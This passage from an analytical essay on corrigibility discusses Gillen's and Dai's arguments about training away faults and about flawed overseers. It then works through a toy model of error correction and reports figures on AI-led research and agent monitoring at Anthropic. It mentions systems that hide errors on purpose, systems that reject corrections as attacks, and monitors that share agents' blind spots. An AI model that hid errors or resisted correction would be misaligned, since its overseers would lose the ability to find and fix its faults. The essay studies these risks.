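Repairs can also destroy evidence. When developers notice bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train the model to stop. The behaviour disappears, but they may not know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

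In the comments, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI begins to notice a problem and warns its developers while it still wants their help. Gillen agreed this could sometimes happen, for example if the AI gradually came to understand more than its overseer. But he argued that other changes would be sudden, since someone who sees that a habit works against their goals may reject it at once.

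Another reader pointed out that people often take a long time to change a habit they have rejected, and that they usually leave a religion in stages. The reader imagined a believer who takes every doubt to a pastor, who settles each one before it can grow. Gillen thought this was a decent analogy for developers who catch an AI's changes of mind and redirect them.

Developers might protect a model's belief in the same way that a closed group protects its own. If a model's outputs begin to cast doubt on something it has learned and its developers train that doubt away, they may have prevented a dangerous change or, if the belief was wrong, preserved an error.

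Gillen concludes that this approach to corrigibility is nearly certain to fail. Gillen reached this estimate by imagining faults that would pass every available test and judging how plausible each one is, but acknowledges that someone looking for such faults may find too many. The argument is a good reason not to treat passing the tests as proof of corrigibility, but "nearly certain" is much harder to justify. Gillen also accepts that better tools would improve the odds somewhat, and that developers who realised how little they could detect might stop and look for a design they understood better.

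### When the overseer is wrong

So far, everyone has used the overseer as the standard for judging the AI. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) objects that the overseer's values may be distorted too. Dai's examples include people who avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, communities that reward moral certainty, and powerful people who choose advisers who agree with them.

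A corrigible AI could faithfully serve an overseer with flawed values. It would bring its own values into line with the overseer's without correcting those flaws. An overseer who disliked criticism might even ask the AI to filter it out. Dai argues that for the result to be good, there must be a basin of attraction around good human values as well as around corrigibility. But if there is a basin around good values, other approaches could rely on it too, which weakens the case for preferring corrigibility.

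Abram Demski, another researcher, guessed in reply that there is a broad basin for systems that are careful in the right way. Such a system would look for mistakes in its reasoning using its current best idea of what a mistake is. If it started close enough to the truth, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Demski thinks that general principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and that a system can check those principles by seeing which work in practice.

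Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. Dai estimated in 2022 that at most the equivalent of three people worked full-time on how to reason about philosophy, or about what we should want to want, in relation to the risks of AI.

Someone else suggested that corrigibility at least reduces the risk of lock-in, where mistaken values become permanent. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear objections could lock in mistakes through an obedient AI. If an AI instead learned people's values, including their attitudes to criticism, researchers could inspect what it had learned and might notice the problem.

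Demski's reply is strongest where results clearly show whether a method works. A bad method of predicting the weather will produce bad forecasts, but the holder of a bad moral principle may approve of its results. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the system removes errors faster than it adds them.

### A toy model

A simple calculation illustrates how the answer can depend on the starting point. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

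Let *e* be the share of a system's judgments that are wrong, from 0 to 1. In each revision, the system looks for its errors and fixes those it finds. Because it uses its own judgment to do this, it finds fewer when more of its judgments are wrong. Suppose it catches the share 1 − *ce*, or none if that number is negative, where *c* measures how badly errors damage the error detector. The revision also adds new errors, *n*. While the detector still works, the system misses the share *ce* of its errors, so:

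next error = *e* × *ce* + *n* = *ce*² + *n*

Once *ce* reaches 1, the detector catches nothing and each revision simply adds *n*, until every judgment is wrong.

With *c* = 2 and *n* = 0.09, a system that starts at 0.20 catches 60% of its errors, which leaves 0.08. The revision adds 0.09, bringing the total to 0.17. A system that starts at 0.40 catches only 20%, which leaves 0.32, and ends at 0.41. Both systems follow the same rule, but the first improves and the second gets slightly worse.

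The error stays the same when *ce*² + *n* = *e*, which has the solutions:

*e* = [1 ± √(1 − 4*cn*)] / 2*c*

With these numbers, the solutions are about 0.12 and 0.38. A system that starts below 0.38, in the basin of attraction, settles at 0.12, and one that starts above 0.38 gets worse with every revision.

We can add an outside corrector, such as a team of human reviewers. It removes half of the errors the system missed, and then the revision adds new ones. The table compares the results with and without the corrector.

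| Starting error | Outside corrector | After 1 revision | After 5 revisions | After 10 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | No | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.36 | No | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With the outside corrector, every system ends at 0.10, even one that starts with every judgment wrong. A weaker corrector that removed only 20% of the missed errors would still bring every system to about 0.11, though a very bad system would take much longer to recover.

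This works only if the system accepts the corrections. Suppose it stops accepting them once its error exceeds 0.60, because it then mistakes most of them for attacks. A system that starts at 0.59 still recovers, but one that starts at 0.61 gets steadily worse. The outside corrector has moved the edge of the basin from 0.38 to 0.60, and a system beyond that edge is like Hobson's probe after its receiver fails.

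If 4*cn* is greater than 1, the equation has no solution, so there is no basin, and even a perfect system eventually fails without outside help. With *c* = 2, this happens when *n* is above 0.125. If *n* is 0.13, a system that starts without errors reaches 0.24 after ten revisions and 0.30 after twenty, so it appears to be settling down, but it reaches 0.90 after thirty.

### What the toy model leaves out

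Real errors differ in how easily a system can correct them and how much damage they do. A system might reduce its total error by fixing hundreds of arithmetic mistakes, while one false belief that is also built into its error detector stays entrenched. An error about when to trust people could also do more damage than many errors about geography.

The toy model assumes that finding an error is the same as fixing it. Gillen objects that developers may only hide the error, and the self-play experiment showed that a correction can teach a new mistake. The model also assumes that the outside corrector in the table works equally well at every level of error, but a real corrector might be another AI model with the same blind spots or a person the system has misled. The calculation also leaves out systems that hide their errors on purpose.

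The numbers *c* and *n* would also change as systems improved. If Christiano is right that smarter systems predict their overseers better, errors might do less damage to the detector. But smarter systems could also make larger changes to themselves, and each change might introduce more new errors. Both numbers would be hard to measure in a real system, because developers can count only the errors they or their tools can detect.

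People may not agree on what counts as an error in values. Dai's overseer and Dai's critics would each calculate a different *e* for the same system.

### How much AI systems already revise themselves

AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision.

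The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The figures therefore depend partly on a model's judgment of its own role.

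METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found that AI is speeding up this work when it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

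Readers can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

People still choose goals and review results, so this is not yet the closed loop of the toy model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale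 models.

Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. The company calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Human reviewers have become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than they can read it.

People see only a small part of what the agents do. IT Home reports that one monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions Anthropic's agents attempted in August. Another flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and only the 50 or so highest-priority ones go to a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but if the monitors share the agents' blind spots, the most important cases may never reach a human reviewer.

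In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment.

*When AI builds itself* considers both outcomes in the toy model. Models might find solutions to alignment that people have missed, or today's rare faults might compound as models build their successors. The paper also raises the possibility that nobody will manage to build the tools needed to tell which is happening. The toy system with no basin would be hard for any such tool to diagnose, because its error rises by only 0.06 between its tenth and twentieth revisions.
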